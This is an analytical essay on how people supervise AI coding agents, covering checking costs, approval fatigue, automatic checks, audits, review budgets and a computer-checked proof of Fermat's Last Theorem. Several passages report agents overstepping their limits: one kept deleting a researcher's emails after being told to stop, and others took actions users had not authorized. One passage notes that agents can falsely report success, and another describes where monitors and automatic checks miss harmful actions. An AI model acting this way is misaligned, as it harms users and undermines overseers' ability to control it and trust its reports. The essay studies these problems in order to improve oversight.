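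The one-hour repair in the top row is a third of the task's length, about the proportion METR estimated in 2025 for code that had already passed its tests. In the third row, the check still catches three out of four failures, but the developer would spend less time writing the code without the agent. With that check, delegation takes more time than it saves once a late repair takes more than about 7.7 hours. The developer may not notice, because each task still seems to take much less than three hours on the day, and the later repair looks like a separate problem.

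Skipping the check whenever an agent reports no problems would save time overall only if finding faults late didn't add too much to the repair. Suppose that checking takes 30 of the 45 minutes and that agents succeed 46% of the time. If they wrote clean reports after successes and after failures at the same rates as in Multi-step SWE, about 46% of the clean reports would be wrong. Skipping the check would then save time only if finding a fault late added less than about 66 minutes to the repair. With reports as informative as those of Claude Opus 5.5, the best in that benchmark, the limit would be about 84 minutes.

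The calculation leaves out the cost of running the agent and counts every human minute equally, although forty-five minutes of uninterrupted checking may be easier to fit into a day than fifteen three-minute requests. It also depends on people checking the hundredth result as carefully as the first, which is doubtful.

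## How well people can supervise, and what can replace constant watching

Putting a person in charge of an agent does not guarantee that they can catch its mistakes. Suppose the agent in the web application migration asks for permission to run a script that adds a column to the customer table. The developer can stop it only if they are paying attention when the request appears, understand what the script does, and remember that the accounting programs read the same table. They also need time to look into it and a working way to stop the agent.

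Telling an agent to stop can also fail. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and continued when told to stop.

### What people miss when they check

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people find faults in an agent's code. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

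Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases they checked the code beyond the compulsory minimum, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40, and this produced evidence of the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they saw the evidence but did not realise what it meant. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

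More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

These were small tasks with planted defects, and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average is a poor guide to ordinary work. The gap between confidence and success is harder to dismiss, because a supervisor who feels sure after checking the wrong thing has no reason to check again.

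### Approval fatigue

Many harnesses have a person approve actions one by one. People can develop approval fatigue, meaning they scrutinize requests less after seeing many similar ones. A similar effect was known before agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites research in which repeated exposure to security warnings reduced people's attention to them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of how well people supervise a coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, in which a language model judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

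Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default in its own product. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why five out of six testers approved a dangerous command early in the session.

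These testers would have added little to the automatic check, since they caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan sets the direction of the work, which a developer can easily have an opinion on, while a permission prompt may show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. The paper analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. Inadequate human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them, usually because the user had switched on automatic approval (80 reports) and sometimes because the prompt was uninformative (31).

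People did much better in Yan's experiment, which did not involve coding. Participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assignment, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Yan described each action in plain language, and 18 prompts are too few to tire most people. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 88% of this group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, the most often approved of the seven.

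### Do better agents make worse supervisors?

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can make the human operator's job harder. The designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, asked how well society had dealt with these problems three decades later. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". One can set it out in four premises:

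1. As agents improve, their errors become rarer.
2. People pay less attention to a system that rarely makes errors.
3. People who stop doing a kind of work lose the skill they need to judge it.
4. The errors that remain are harder to see.

If all four hold, a better agent has a supervisor who is less likely to catch its mistakes.

There is strong evidence that AI agents make fewer errors on tasks of a fixed length as they improve, but people give better agents longer tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still needed help with, or failed at, more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Someone who delegates such work sees many failures, unlike an operator whose plant runs smoothly for months. Errors are much rarer among the single actions that people review in permission prompts.

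Bainbridge relied on vigilance experiments from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests that attention also falls when people supervise agents. Dissanayake and colleagues found something similar on a much smaller scale. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent had visibly failed in the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. Those 11 cases came from only six people.

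Field data support the same conclusion but have another possible explanation. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest reviews to the latest. Approval of human code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely cause and take the drop in comments as evidence for it. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and the study did not measure whether the agents' code had improved.

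The premise that supervisors' skills fade has the weakest support in evidence from AI agents. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who only monitors may become an inexperienced one, because control skills deteriorate without use and knowledge of a process develops only through practice. The first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and later operators would not have that background. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of lost skills among AI users, people's own reports, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this directly measures whether people who supervise agents for years catch fewer errors. Losing skill seems likely to make them worse at it, given how much better the advanced programmers did in the silent-defect tasks.

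**Less visible errors.** Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. The evidence from AI covers only a few kinds of work. In Laban and colleagues' tests, the stronger models' errors were harder to see, and in coding, some errors remain because no test covers them.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is about the supervisor, not the finished work. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 10% of tasks and its supervisor catches 80% of them, so 2% of tasks end with an uncaught error. A better agent makes serious errors in only 1% of tasks, but its inattentive supervisor catches only 20% of them. Then 0.8% of tasks end with an uncaught error, which is safer than before even though the supervisor is much worse. Total harm still rises if the company delegates more than two and a half times as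 many tasks, or if the rarer errors are much more harmful.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts. They agree that better logs and explanations would help, but argue that users seldom read them closely and that a wrong explanation can mislead. They also doubt that training will make oversight unnecessary, because training agents on the approvals of tired people may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This feedback loop is a hypothesis that the paper does not test with an experiment.

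Some evidence supports the objection about adaptation. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. In the second round, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. In ordinary work, few people find out so soon what they missed.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular work without AI. Such practice uses up some of the time the agent saves. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

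### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise agents outside experiments. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. But interruptions also become more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

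Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large company, and found a similar variety of methods. The developers set limits before a run, planned the work with the agent, watched it live or reviewed the result afterwards. Someone who does two or three of these well may not need to approve each command. But some of the developers interviewed also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

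Anthropic's averages would look the same if some experienced users had stopped watching while others watched more closely. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have changed the setting just because they disliked it. In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so an interruption does not always mean that the user caught an error.

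To tell neglect from monitoring, one would need to know how many serious errors each method lets through. Anthropic's August article partly answers this, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, and people doing riskier work may prefer manual approval. Still, the result is not evidence that people who leave routine approvals to an automatic check are careless. These figures do not cover sessions where approvals were turned off with nothing in their place, which is how a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started.

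The autonomy study also covers agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. About 73% of these agents' tool calls appeared to have some human involvement. This is an upper limit because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but at that rate an agent would take about eight such actions in a run of 1,000.

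### Alternatives to approving everything

| Method | What it saves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only for irreversible actions | Nearly all prompts | Harm from reversible actions, and actions whose effects the harness misjudges |
| Checkpoints at milestones | Interruptions during each stage | Damage done before the next checkpoint |
| Independent automatic check | Attention to routine actions | Faults that the checking model overlooks or has no instructions to look for |
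| Undo | Review in advance | Emails, payments and leaks, and any fault that nobody notices |
| Random audits | Most of the review | Most individual errors |

At the rate Anthropic measured, someone who approved only irreversible actions would see about one request in 125. They would probably not see the request to add the new column to the customer table, because the developer can delete the column again. By then, however, the accounting programs have crashed. The harness also has to identify what an action will do. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, and simulated a user who forbids a whole category. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category.

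Another group in Yan's experiment set rules of this kind before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. The share of overreach they then blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve or reject every action. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, 133 had a participant's approval. Perhaps people assumed their rules had already dealt with the dangerous requests, but the experiment cannot show why this happened.

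Checkpoints let a person judge related changes together. If the developer reviewed each of the ten parts of the migration, they would see the redesigned form in part two before the agent copied its style elsewhere. Such a review is less like approving a command and more like judging a plan, which users seem to take seriously. But a large batch of changes can be as tiring to read as the prompts it replaces.

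Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check by a model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence the check. In an early test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorized, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Being asked to clean up a pull request, for example, does not give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic does not consider the check a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

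The check also screens only for dangerous actions. Edits to files inside the project skip it because version control can undo them, so it would not detect that the payments page does not work.

An automatic check can also decide which actions a person reviews. In Yan's third group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, not much less than the 59.6% in the group that reviewed every action, and they had only ten actions to review instead of 18.

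Undoing an agent's actions works well for files but badly for anything that has left the system. Someone also has to notice the fault before too much other work relies on it.

Random audits are better at revealing a recurring problem than at preventing a particular error. Suppose two of an agent's 200 daily actions are harmful and a person carefully checks ten at random. The chance of picking at least one harmful action is about 10% on a single day but 87% over 20 working days.

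Mitchell and colleagues suggest auditing the supervisors as well, by planting known errors to see whether they notice, much as the vendor did with Anthropic's testers. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the machine. Telling reviewers about the tests might reduce that problem. Someone would also have to remove every planted error the reviewers missed.

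### A review budget

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. It contrasts a check that sends five actions a day to a person with one that sends 500. Its results come from modelling, not from tests on people.

If an agent takes 200 actions a day and a person reviews each for 30 seconds, the review takes 100 minutes. Reviewing only the riskiest 5% for five minutes each takes 50 minutes and gives each of those ten actions ten times as much attention, but it leaves the other 190 unreviewed.

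Let $r$ be the share of harmful actions that end up among the riskiest 5%. Let $d_{\text{long}}$ and $d_{\text{short}}$ be the chances that a person recognises a harmful action in a five-minute and a 30-second review. The selective review catches more if

$$r \times d_{\text{long}} > d_{\text{short}}.$$

Suppose a five-minute review catches 80% of the harmful actions it covers. To match quick approvals of every action, the actions selected for review must include 17% of the harmful ones if quick approvals catch 13.6%, as with Anthropic's testers, or 75% if they catch 60%, as in Yan's experiment. Selective review is therefore easy to justify where people approve actions with little scrutiny, and harder to justify where they still read what they approve.

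The person could spend the 50 minutes saved checking ten more actions, chosen at random from the other 190. This would stop few errors, but over time it would show what the selection was missing.

The time a person has for review does not grow with the number of agents. If the agents took 2,000 actions a day, reviewing the riskiest 5% for five minutes each would take more than eight hours. In 50 minutes, a person could still review only ten actions, or one in 200 of the day's total.

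### A proof that nobody had to read

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Mathematicians have had a proof since 1995, but dozens of Claude agents wrote this one in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They took 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines. The only mathematical input from people was occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, about what to do next.

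Reading 13 million lines at one line per second would take about 90 forty-hour weeks. Nobody had to, because the Lean proof checker rejects a proof if any step does not follow from the ones before it. An agent could still waste time by making a mistake or falsely reporting success.

The remaining task was to confirm that the agents had proved the right theorem without assuming anything they should have proved. A separate program compared their statement of the theorem with the one in Mathlib, Lean's main public library. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps.

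Even with a perfect verifier, several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers including members of Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). It keeps a map of all the theorem statements and their dependencies, which helped agents choose what to prove next and work in parallel. Once Lean had accepted a theorem, other agents could safely build on it, whereas the agents in Multi-step SWE had no such assurance about their own earlier code.

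Lean also cannot show how valuable a proof is. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same work thinks we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result.

Most work has no verifier like this because nobody can fully specify what counts as correct. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, but "the application should behave as it did before" covers the old application's behaviour on every possible input, including behaviour that nobody planned but somebody relies on. Tests cover only some of those inputs. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents, without active human intervention, wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The compiler can build Linux, which is a demanding test, but a compiler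 that passes it can still translate other programs wrongly.

Other requirements depend on people or on systems outside the project. For example, no program on the developer's machine can prove that customers will understand the new forms. According to Anthropic's autonomy study, checking an agent's work in fields such as law, medicine and finance may also take considerable effort.

A program may be able to check parts of a job even if it cannot verify the whole. In the migration, a program can compare the schema as well as how the old and new applications respond to the same recorded requests. The developer can then spend the review time on the forms, the payments and anything else the programs cannot check.
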